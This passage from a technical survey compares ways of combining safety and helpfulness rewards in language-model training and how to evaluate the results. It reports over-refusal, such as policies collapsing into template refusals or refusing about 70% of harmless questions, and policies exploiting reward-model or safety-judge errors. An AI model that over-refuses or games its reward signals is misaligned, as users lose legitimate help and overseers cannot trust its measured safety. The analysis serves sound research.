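In this formula, j is the answer, k the reward, w_k its weight, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A is ±0.71 when the two answers have totals of 0 and 1, because they differ on only one reward, and ±1.41 when the totals are 0 and 2, because they differ on both. The batch step divides every answer's advantage by the same number, which preserves this distinction and stops the advantages from growing as the team adds rewards. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to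 converge. *CorrGRPO* (2026) replaces the batch divisor with one based on correlations, but for GDPO this only rescales the whole batch by a common factor.

MO-GRPO, a method from 2025, also normalises rewards separately before adding them. On the four sedative answers, GRPO and GDPO (before its batch step) give these advantages:

| Answer | GRPO on the sum | GDPO, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | −0.43 | −0.36 |
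| B: risks explained, with a useful next step | 1.71 | 1.28 |
| C: curt refusal | −0.43 | −0.29 |
| D: vague reply | −0.85 | −0.63 |

GDPO breaks the tie between the dangerous instructions and the refusal, but only just, and it still prefers the dangerous instructions to the vague reply. The reason is that within one prompt GDPO is a weighted sum too. If σ_k is the group's standard deviation for reward k, the formula rearranges to

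A(j) = Σ_k (w_k / σ_k) · r_k(j) − a constant

The standard deviations are 0.308 for safety and 0.316 for helpfulness, so GDPO weights safety about 1.03 times as heavily as helpfulness. A team that wants the refusal clearly ahead still has to set the weights itself. Doubling the safety weight w moves A to −1.98 and C to 0.68.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish answers with equal weighted totals, while separate normalisation generally can. But GDPO also has ties, at a different set of weights. Suppose three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the normalised advantages are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15). With equal weights they cancel, and GDPO gives no signal, just like GRPO. Liu and colleagues use this example but mistakenly write that GDPO would give non-zero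 advantages.

That may be the right outcome, because answers with equal totals should get equal treatment if the team values the two rewards equally. Cancellation also helps with the refusal and the dangerous instructions whose totals differed by 0.01, because GDPO gives both an advantage of zero.

### Why separate normalisation can distort safety

GDPO's implicit weights change from prompt to prompt because they depend on how much each score varies. Suppose a group has two answers about vitamins. A full answer scores 0.9 for both safety and helpfulness, and a hedged one scores 1.0 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness. The full answer has the higher total, 1.8 against 1.6, so GRPO reinforces it. GDPO treats the safety gap of 0.1 as equal to the helpfulness gap of 0.3, so the advantages cancel. If the team doubles the weight on safety, the full answer still has the higher weighted total, 2.7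 against 2.6, but GDPO now reinforces the hedged answer. On harmless questions, where safety scores differ little and partly at random, GDPO could therefore encourage over-refusal. The ε in its formula doesn't prevent this, because ε matters only when the scores are almost identical.

Separate normalisation also hides how severe a violation is. If three answers score 0 for safety and a fourth scores −1, the fourth gets a normalised safety advantage of −1.73. It would get the same advantage if it scored −10. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, lists as a related limitation that GDPO treats safety as just one of its five normalised rewards.

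The team can avoid both problems by dividing each score by its own constant, which stays the same for every prompt. *ORPG* calibrates its helpfulness and safety scores in roughly this way, using statistics from 512 prompts kept out of training. Fixed divisors put the scores on comparable scales while preserving the difference between a small safety gap and a large one.

### GDPO's results on tools, mathematics and code

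None of Liu and colleagues' three tasks concerns safety. In the tool-use task, they trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software functions correctly in a fixed format. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the larger model, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so GDPO also changed their relative weights. A GRPO run with a larger weight on format would show how much of the gain came from this change in weights.

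The mathematics task rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a hard competition, were:

| Model | Accuracy: start | GRPO | GDPO | Too long: start | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

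GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but all three models were less accurate after training than before. The two methods were closer on easier tests, where GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. These results suggest that separate normalisation reduces damage to other qualities but does not necessarily prevent it.

On programming problems with two rewards, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs.

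Independent results are weaker. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* compared GDPO with GRPO on science questions, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. GDPO's overall score was 3.5 points higher with one starting model, 0.1 higher with another and 0.7 lower with the third. However, the paper's formula for GDPO normalises the summed advantages within each group instead of across the batch, which again makes reward totals of 0 and 1 indistinguishable from totals of 0 and 2. If the code follows the formula, this was not a fair test of GDPO.

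The same paper's method, PRISM, waits until the model generates text to combine the rewards. It trains one version of the policy per reward, plus a version that learns to produce answers that fail on any reward. The versions share a network but start from different learned prefixes. For each token, PRISM adds the scores from the reward-specific versions, subtracts those from the failure version, and samples from the result. A team can change how much each reward counts without retraining, but with three rewards it must run four versions for every token. PRISM's benefit also varied greatly across the three starting models, where it beat the best alternative by 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points.

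### Rewards that count only after another goal is met

In the mathematics runs, models learned to keep their answers short within about 100 updates, and their accuracy fell during that time. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were too long, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

A conditional reward worked better. It pays for an easy goal only if the answer has met a harder one:

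conditional r_k = r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

where r_l is the score for the harder goal and t is the threshold. Liu and colleagues paid for brevity only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Changes to the weight on length also had more predictable effects once the reward was conditional.

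For the medical team, helpfulness could count only if safety is at least 0.5. The sedative totals become 1.6 for B, 1.1 for C, 1.0 for D and 0.2 for A, which puts the dangerous instructions last by a wide margin. GDPO gives the same order, with advantages of 2.23, 0.32, 0.09 and −2.65. Unlike Llama 2's switch, this rule still rewards helpfulness among safe answers to risky questions. But like the switch, it is sensitive to errors near the threshold.

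The team should choose the condition by priority rather than difficulty. Refusing is often an easy way to score well on safety, so a team that followed the "easy goal after hard goal" rule literally would reward safety only when the answer was helpful. With a helpfulness threshold of 0.5, the dangerous instructions would then receive a total reward of 1.1 and the refusal 0.1.

### Combining gradients instead of advantages

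The policy has a gradient for each reward, which points in the direction that raises that reward fastest. As in a shared reward model, two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative. PCGrad, a method from 2020, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them:

g′_safety = g_safety − (g_safety · g_helpfulness / |g_helpfulness|²) · g_helpfulness

and likewise for helpfulness. Suppose a network has just two weights, the safety gradient is (4, 0) and the helpfulness gradient is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4. The table shows how fast each reward changes under three ways of combining them:

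| Update | Direction | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (3, 1) | +12 | −2 |
| Adjust both, then add | (2, 3) | +8 | +1 |
| Adjust only helpfulness, then add | (4, 1) | +16 | −3 |

Adjusting both gradients lets both rewards rise. Adjusting only the helpfulness gradient suits a team that puts safety strictly first, but helpfulness can then fall faster than it would with a plain sum.

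*ORPG* uses these adjustments when gradients conflict and adds a rule for when they agree, because a much longer gradient dominates the sum even without a conflict. The rule moves the sum part of the way towards one in which the ratio of the two lengths is replaced by its square root, and moves it further when the gradients point in more similar directions. With the default settings, if the safety gradient is nine times as long as the helpfulness gradient and their cosine similarity is 0.6, the effective ratio falls from 9 to about 7.

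The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ordinary instructions, with one model scoring usefulness and another scoring harmlessness. They averaged the results over three test sets and three training runs:

| Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| Separate gradients, conflicts removed | 5.21 | 6.71 |
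| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

GDPO's lead over GRPO is small, and for harmlessness it is within the variation between runs. ORPG's lead is much larger, but it may overstate the improvement people would notice. The two models that supplied the training rewards also scored the tests, and the runs had no drift penalty, so part of ORPG's lead may come from exploiting those models' errors. ORPG's harmlessness gain over GRPO also came mostly on ordinary instructions. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the test set most focused on safety, GRPO raised harmlessness from 6.40 to 6.94, and ORPG raised it to 6.97.

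Almost all of ORPG's gain came from balancing the lengths of gradients that already agreed, rather than from removing conflicts between them. The researchers recorded no conflicts in the runs that simply added the gradients. The runs with a conflict-removal step also had none to remove, so the small difference between those two rows must be chance.

In a mathematics test that rewarded accuracy and brevity, ORPG reached 66.7% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for GRPO and 59.3% for GDPO. But simply adding the separate gradients reached 66.0%. All the separate-gradient versions compared lengths only among correct answers, much as a conditional reward would, and this probably explains most of their advantage over GRPO and GDPO.

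Keeping gradients separate requires a backward pass for each reward and memory for each gradient. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a second gradient takes another 8 GB at 16 bits per number. The medical team would also have to extend ORPG's two-reward rule to include warmth.

### Nine algorithms on several models

Lu and Jiang ran the broadest comparison. They tested five methods that combine rewards, including a fixed weighted sum and a Lagrangian method, and four that combine gradients or set weights using each objective's training signals. The main task was mathematics, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and brevity. They recorded interference in a run if one quality fell well below its peak while another improved.

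They ran ten algorithms, including their own method, COVER, on each of three small models. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the quality that fell. Of those 19 runs, 18 used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the fixed weighted sum caused interference. The pattern was similar under GRPO. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. A result from one model is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm will protect other qualities on a different model.

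A control run helps show that the rewards were interfering with each other. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone, but at 0.359 when trained on the sum of all three rewards. Yet the gradients for the three rewards seldom conflicted, so a team can't assume that nothing will get worse just because the gradients don't conflict.

COVER tracks each quality's within-prompt covariance with the advantage that training actually applies. If the covariance falls below a target, COVER raises that quality's weight λ:

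log λ ← log λ + α · max(0, target − covariance)

With α at 1 and a covariance 0.1 below the target, the weight grows by about 10%. It never shrinks, unlike a Lagrangian multiplier.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a high covariance target for accuracy reduced the drop in accuracy from its peak from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but it lowered the brevity score from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every update until it made up 74% of the total. A simple schedule could raise the weight in the same way. Targets within the covariance's usual range didn't reduce the drop, and under GRPO, COVER only matched the fixed weighted sum. COVER also didn't stop the coverage score from collapsing on the summarisation task.

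The safety test, in which harmlessness started at 0.999, shows a weakness in COVER. A score that can hardly vary has a covariance near zero, which COVER wrongly treats as a sign of a problem. It therefore raised harmlessness to about 70% of the total weight, although the score had almost no room to improve. If the medical team's safety scores were near their ceiling and varied mostly through noise, COVER would amplify that noise.

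### When no sampled answer is both safe and helpful

All these methods change only how reinforcement is divided among answers the policy has already produced. If a group contains only the dangerous sedative instructions, the curt refusal and the vague reply, no advantage can directly reinforce the answer that explains the risks and offers a useful next step.

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether drawing more samples solves this. They drew 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt from a safety dataset. More than 30% of the answers got the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and drawing more answers didn't raise the best scores. They then used DPO to train on pairs chosen from the samples, mixing safety and helpfulness data. The model won 54.4% of helpfulness comparisons with 16 samples per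 prompt and 54.3% with 64, while more than 99% of its answers to harmful requests were harmless.

Changing the prompts worked better. The MORA method finds prompts whose answers score poorly on helpfulness and has a language model merge each with a request with a complementary purpose. For example, a question about stopping a sedative quickly might become one about which withdrawal symptoms to watch for and how to plan a reduction with a doctor. The policy answers several versions, and MORA keeps the one with the widest reward gap between an acceptable and an unacceptable answer. In a test with a different helpfulness dataset, the MORA model gave harmless answers 96.5% of the time and won 79.1% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 94.0% and 70.1% for the strongest alternative. Some of that gain may come from training on fresh answers from the policy, since the competing methods used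 existing answers.

Huang and colleagues didn't test PPO or GRPO, so the wider claim that no update rule can help is an inference from how the updates work. The claim is also a little too strong, because a network can generalise from good answers to other prompts. The team can check for the problem before training by counting how often its sampled answers score well on both safety and helpfulness. If 2% of the answers to a question score well on both, a group of 8 samples has a 15% chance of containing one, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. If none do, the team should write example answers or revise the prompts before choosing an update rule.

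## Comparing models trained with separate and combined rewards

Because equal total rewards lead to the same best policy, separate reward models can beat a combined one only if their totals are more accurate or the training runs differ in some other way. The runs usually do differ. For example, Safe RLHF removed the safety limit as well as the separate labels when it tested a single overall label.

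### What a fair comparison holds equal

| Hold equal | What can mislead otherwise |
|---|---|
| Labels | Three questions about each pair give the separate models three times as many judgements. |
| Total reward-model size | Averaging three models with independent errors of 0.3 cuts the error to 0.17, even if all three learned the same thing. |
| Compute | One design may get more policy updates or more sampled answers. |
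| Tuning effort | If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of nine equally good settings beats a single run by about 1.5 points on average. |
| Distance from the starting policy | Adding three uncorrelated scores of equal spread gives a total with 1.7 times the spread, so the same drift penalty restrains the policy less. |

Differences in reward scale between the two designs can change how far their policies drift from the starting model. Multiplying every reward by 1.7, for example, has the same effect as dividing β, the weight on the drift penalty, by 1.7. GRPO's normalisation removes such differences in scale, but its policies can still drift by different amounts. Researchers can therefore train each design at several values of β and compare policies with the same KL divergence from the starting model.

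These comparisons also need several training runs per design. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of policies that can abstain from acting, found that results varied more between training runs than between reward designs. Testing one run on thousands of questions doesn't average out this variation, because all the answers come from the same run. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8. With five runs of each design, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 1.3.

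The final judge should be independent of the training rewards. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a new limit on policy updates, used HH-RLHF both to train its reward model and to supply training prompts. It warns that this overlap may inflate scores, and that the bias need not cancel out in comparisons between methods, even though every method shares it.

The comparison also needs a task on which the rewards conflict. On the summarisation task in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, where quality and faithfulness scores were almost independent, training a new policy for each weighting of the two hardly changed the results. Comparing separate and combined rewards on that task would probably show little difference, whichever design was better.

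### MORLAIF's principles

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) reports an early direct comparison. In its method, MORLAIF, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the better of two answers to each HH-RLHF prompt, judging on only one principle at a time. The paper refers to 12 principles but lists 13, including factuality, toxicity, sycophancy, empathy and conciseness. Williams trained a reward model for each principle, combined their scores with a formula, and trained five policies with PPO, ranging in size from GPT-2-medium to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

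The baseline used a single reward model. GPT-3.5-Turbo also supplied its labels, but judged the answers by broader principles from Anthropic's constitution, a list of rules for AI behaviour.

GPT-4-Turbo preferred MORLAIF's answers for all five policies. The advantage was very large for GPT-2-medium and smaller for larger policies, and Williams acknowledges that the method may help less at the scale of leading models. In 4,238 comparisons of the Llama versions, crowdworkers also preferred MORLAIF by a large margin. GPT-4 preferred MORLAIF on Llama about as often as the crowdworkers either preferred it or declared a tie. Without the option of a tie, the crowdworkers would presumably have split those cases between the two models, so GPT-4 seems to have favoured MORLAIF more than they did.

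MORLAIF used a separate judgement for every principle, about a dozen reward models instead of one, and different questions. Any of these could explain its advantage. Combining a dozen noisy scores can improve accuracy even if they all measure the same thing. Williams cites earlier work in which ensembles trained on a single objective outperformed one reward model.

To test this explanation, Williams designed a control in which 12 reward models are trained on the baseline's ordinary combined labels and their scores are merged with MORLAIF's formulas. If the control did as well as MORLAIF, the benefit would come from having many models, not from separating the principles. But Williams doesn't report in the text how the control performed, and claims an advantage only over a single reward model. Accuracy fell when Williams removed principles, but removing a principle also removes a model, so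 this result doesn't show which of the two matters.

The weighted sum also had the advantage that Williams fitted its weights by logistic regression to human preferences, which weren't used for the baseline. This doesn't explain the whole result, because formulas without fitted weights, such as the minimum, the median and the product, did about as well, both at predicting human preferences and when GPT-4 judged GPT-2-medium policies trained with them. But the crowdworkers saw only policies trained with the weighted sum, so the fitted weights may have contributed to the human result.

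The lack of a detectable difference between formulas shouldn't reassure the medical team much, because some of MORLAIF's principles were fairly strongly correlated. When most scores agree, their minimum, median and average tend to favour the same answer. The formulas differ more when safety and helpfulness conflict, as in the sedative example.

MORLAIF shows a practical benefit of separate scores. The regression gave sycophancy a negative weight because people tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. A developer could set that weight to zero without collecting new labels. Williams found that doing so made predictions of human preferences slightly less accurate, but it might still produce a better assistant.

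### Four scores or their average

In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared separate and combined rewards using the same labels. They trained a small reward model to score politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and used the average of the four scores as the reward for GRPO. They trained another reward model to predict the average directly. They ran this comparison only on their smallest policy, which had 0.5 billion parameters.

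| Policy | Safety | Meaningfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Trained on four scores, averaged | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Trained on one combined score | up to 0.72 | down 0.02 |

The policy trained on one combined score also refused slightly more often than necessary. Li and colleagues conclude that the four separate scores kept the qualities in balance, because the policy lost reward whenever an answer wasn't meaningful or actionable. But an accurate combined score penalises such an answer by the same amount. If meaningfulness drops by 0.4, the average of the four scores drops by 0.1, whether the reward is computed from one output or four.

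The two designs give the same combined score in the simplest case, where both reward models add linear outputs to the same frozen network and fit them by least squares. The predictions are then a linear function of the labels, so averaging four predictions gives the same number as predicting the average. Li and colleagues trained the whole network, so learning four scores could have made the four-output model's total more accurate. They report no accuracy figure for the single-output model that would test this.

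The differences are also small, at 0.02. The paper gives the starting policy a combined score of 0.54, but its four scores average 0.51, and that 0.03 gap is larger than the differences being compared. Li and colleagues used no drift penalty and report no repeated runs. The single-output model can't score meaningfulness, so the test scores must have come from the four-output model, which was also used to train one of the two policies.

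### Pragma-VL and the collapse into refusals

The largest gap comes from *Pragma-VL*, which trains a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness and chose weights for the two according to the question. The researchers compared three reward models built on the same base network:

- The single model predicts only the weighted total.
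- The sequential model learns the two quality scores, then freezes them and trains a small network to turn them into a total.
- The parallel model learns the two scores and the total together.

The table shows how often each reward model's total score ranked a pair correctly and how the resulting policies performed. The win rates compare each policy with the original model on the BeaverTails-V benchmark. The last two columns come from SIUO, a test in which a harmless image and a harmless text can combine into a dangerous request.

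| Reward model | Correct rankings | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | SIUO: effective | SIUO: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 79.1% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 46.7% | 41.9% |
| Sequential | 85.5% | 51.4% | 52.6% | 95.8% | 39.2% |
| Parallel | 96.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 95.2% | 63.5% |

The policy trained with the single reward model collapsed into giving template refusals to both dangerous and legitimate questions. It scored badly even on harmlessness, which BeaverTails-V measures by the quality of refusals as well as whether the model refuses.

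The parallel policy may have had an extra advantage, because its results are those of the full Pragma-VL method, which first trains the policy to recognise dangerous images. The paper doesn't say whether the other two policies had this training. Without it, the parallel policy's SIUO safety score was 59.9% and its helpfulness win rate was 58.5%, so most of its lead on these measures remains.

The single model's collapse is still odd. All three reward models trained on the same data, which included formulaic answers from an earlier single-output run as examples to reject, so the single model should have learned to give such answers low scores. One failed run isn't enough to tell whether single-output models generally collapse or this one trained badly.

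The sequential model had a different limitation, because its final network received only the two quality scores and not the question. An answer rated 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness should get a total of 1 on a question where only helpfulness counts, and −1 where only harmlessness counts. No fixed formula can produce both totals from the same two scores. The medical team would have the same problem if it used one formula for questions about vitamins and questions about overdoses.

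Pragma-VL's three reward models each use one shared network, and none of the comparisons includes independent reward models. The results therefore support giving a network separate outputs, but provide little evidence about whether to give each quality its own network. The parallel model, which did best, also shared the most training between qualities.

### The assumptions behind Pragma-VL's theorem

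The paper also claims to prove that a parallel model has a lower error than a single or sequential one. The proof uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. For one parameter, the variance of the best estimate is 1 divided by the information. If the label for the total supplies 1 unit of information and the two quality labels supply 0.5 each, the parallel model has 2 units, so its variance is half the single model's.

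Adding the units this way is valid only if the labels' errors are independent. In Pragma-VL, the total is a weighted sum of the two quality labels, so it includes their errors, and the proof counts some information twice.

The proof also assumes that one set of parameters can fit every quality correctly, which rules out the interference that Tanwar and Atanasova found in small reward models. It further assumes that the gradient of the total points in broadly the same direction as the gradient of each quality. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.3 and safety 0.7, the two gradients have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6. The dot product of the total's gradient and the helpfulness gradient is then

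0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.6) = −0.12

The assumption fails in this case, which is the kind of conflict that matters most to the medical team. The argument about the sequential model also doesn't match the experiment, because it depends on the second stage of training changing the parameters learned in the first, and the researchers froze those parameters.

### Mixing the labels carefully

A team can also train one policy on a mix of helpfulness and safety labels without a reward model. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025) did this with Mistral-7B in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, using 30,000 helpfulness examples and 30,000 safety examples. Their method, BFPO, sets a target for how strongly the policy should favour the more helpful answer in a pair. The target is 1 if only that answer is safe, 0.5 if both are safe, −0.5 if neither is, and −1 if only the less helpful answer is safe.

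| Training | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval) | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels only | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety labels only | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| DPO, naive mixture | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO, naive mixture | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| PPO with ArmoRM's scores | 10.8 | 64.9% |
| BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2% |

The model trained on the naive mixture with DPO performed very poorly, but one trained on the same mixture with IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss, gave harmless answers 50 percentage points more often. DPO's poor result is therefore not strong evidence against combining labels. Changing the loss made a far larger difference here than switching from naive to careful mixing did under a suitable loss.

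Zhang and colleagues present the PPO run as representative of methods with several rewards. However, they took both scores from ArmoRM, which they suspect didn't distinguish the policy's answers well enough. The run doesn't show how PPO would have performed with reward models trained for the task.

### Training separate policies and merging them

The most thorough form of separation is to train a policy for each quality and merge the finished networks. If θ₀ holds the starting model's weights and θ_i those of the policy trained for quality i, a simple merge is

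θ = θ₀ + Σ_i w_i (θ_i − θ₀)

With coefficients w_i that add up to 1, this is the averaging used in *Rewarded soups*.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared merging with training on mixed data. They used DPO to train versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five groups of preference data, then merged them with 12 existing methods and one of their own, RESM. They also trained single models on three mixtures of the data. Their summary measure is the average percentage gain over the starting model in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness:

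| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | +10.2% | +1.5% |
| Plain weight averaging | +7.4% | 0.0% |
| Rewarded soup | +9.6% | −0.2% |
| Best existing merging method (TSVM) | +13.0% | +2.5% |
| RESM | +15.0% | +3.4% |

Simple averaging did worse than the best mixture on both models. On each model, only three of the 12 existing merging methods beat the best mixture, and only TSVM did so on both. Comparing the best of 12 merging methods with the best of three mixtures also favours merging. The qualities were not fully separated, because two of the five groups combined more than one.

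The summary measure does not show a slight drop in safety on Llama, because its harmlessness component averages a safety test with a test of over-refusal. On the safety test, RESM scored 89.9, compared with 92.1 for the best mixture and 91.2 for the starting model. On the over-refusal test, it scored 69.3, compared with 50.1 for the best mixture. RESM made the model slightly less safe but much less prone to refuse. On Mistral, RESM beat the best mixture on both tests.

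Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two policies for each quality, one on the normal labels and one with every label reversed. Subtracting the second policy's weights from the first's gives a preference vector, and adding the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors to the starting model gives the final policy. These are their results on Llama-3.1-8B:

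| Method | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Refusals of harmless questions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF: one policy, PPO | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| Rewarded soup: merged policies, PPO | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safety-first labels: one policy, DPO | 0.72 | −0.45 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors: merged policies, DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% | 4 hours |
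| Preference vectors: merged policies, PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% | Not given |

Comparing Safe RLHF with the rewarded soup gives weak evidence for merging policies instead of rewards. This is the closest to a fair comparison here, because both methods use PPO and separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The soup scored higher on both qualities with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but lower on both with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. It also took 12 hours longer to train on Llama-3.1-8B.

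The choice between DPO and PPO had a much larger effect. With PPO, the preference-vector policy refused about 70% of harmless questions, although its helpfulness score was the highest in the table. This suggests that the helpfulness scorer did not account for the refusals, so its other scores may also be unreliable. People ranked the DPO version well above Safe RLHF for helpfulness (an average win rate of 78% against 32%) and slightly below it for harmlessness (52% against 55%).

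Preference vectors also move the policy further from its starting point. On Llama-3.1-8B, the weight changes from normal and reversed helpfulness labels had a cosine similarity of −0.71. If the two changes are equally long, the vector between them is

√(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.71) = 1.85

times as long as either. Liang and colleagues report that using full vectors instead of only the changes from normal labels raised helpfulness from 1.45 to 2.00 and harmlessness from 1.27 to 3.25. Some of that gain may come from the longer step. A fairer baseline would stretch the normal-label changes by 1.85 before merging them.

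### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Policy size | What the researchers separated | What they held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | GPT-2-medium to 7B | Labels and reward models, by principle | Starting policy, AI labeller and PPO; not the questions or number of reward models | Separate models won, by less at larger sizes; no stated result for the 12-model control |
| Li and colleagues | 0.5B | Outputs of one reward model | Labels and GRPO; no drift penalty | Slightly better balance with four scores, within plausible noise |
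| *Pragma-VL* | 7B | Outputs of one reward model | Examples and base network; policy preparation unclear | Parallel outputs won; the single-output policy collapsed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | Rewards in the PPO run only | Pre-trained model; not the quality or fit of the reward signal | Careful label mixing won, against a weak multi-reward baseline |
| Yang and colleagues | 7B and 8B | Policies, by group of labels | Data pool and DPO; more merging methods than mixtures | Simple averaging lost to the best mixture; TSVM and RESM beat it |
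| Liang and colleagues | 3B to 8B | Policies, by quality | Starting models and main preference dataset; not compute or distance | Merging improved helpfulness, with mixed results on harmlessness and refusals |

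## Testing that safety rose and nothing else fell

The medical team has to test the finished model with judges and prompts not used in training, because a policy can exploit its reward models' errors. The team also needs a separate result for every quality it wants to protect.

### Judges and prompts from outside the training run

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a reward from Jev, a commercial safety judge that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. They had two other judges score the same answers, for measurement only, to count the harmful answers that Jev had rated safe with high confidence.

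Confident misses fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, according to Qwen3Guard, the main outside judge. When the researchers rounded that probability to a pass or a fail, confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs on Llama-3.1-8B, and by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts. Both policies still looked safer on HarmBench because successful attacks fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a team that relied on HarmBench alone would have accepted them.

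Outside judges make mistakes too. The second outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, found no significant change on the health prompts. In an audit of two other runs, Qwen3Guard flagged some answers that Jev had confidently passed, and people marked only 13.3% of those as harmful. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models with two judge models, which agreed closely about refusals but much less about harmful answers. The medical team should use two unrelated judges for safety and have doctors read a sample of answers, including some that both judges passed.

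New prompts are as important as new judges. In the fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also built tests from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, because older tests had become too easy. Such tests can show improvement clearly but can show little decline, because the old model already did badly on them. To check whether anything got worse, the team also needs prompts that the starting model answers well.

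The tests should also match how people will use the model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model gave harmless answers to 99.3% of single risky messages about suicide and self-harm, but only 60% of longer conversations on the subject were appropriate throughout. One bad reply fails a whole conversation, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer product, the rate for longer conversations rose to 94%. The medical team should test whole conversations, with the system prompt it plans to ship.

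### Qualities that no reward covered

Lee and colleagues trained models with and without a helpfulness score in the reward. Their basic reward covered only harm and unnecessary refusals, and on ordinary instructions the Llama policies trained with it won 23% and 34% of comparisons with the starting model. When the researchers added the helpfulness score, the win rates rose to 59% and 53%. On Qwen2.5-7B, they rose from 17% and 20% to 44% and 47%, so those policies still lost to the starting model. Attacks succeeded less often in three of the four runs with the helpfulness score. With two runs per design, this is modest evidence, but it fits the covariance law because training protected helpfulness much better once the reward included it.

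Some losses are in areas that few safety teams would think to reward. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning* fine-tuned four small models for safety, and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. The medical team should test at least factual accuracy, general ability, answer length and sycophancy, the tendency to put pleasing users ahead of truth or safety.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) offers a low-effort way to look for further candidates to test. It has a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a judge that overweights a given value is to make the policy sycophantic. The team could ask the same about warmth, and about side effects other than sycophancy. The ratings are only guesses about what to test.

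### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Ordinary questions are a poor test of over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two jailbreak defences on a model. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of science, maths and coding questions, but the defences raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones.

Al Hasan and Biswas measured refusals of harmless prompts and harmful answers to toxic ones on another such benchmark, OR-Bench:

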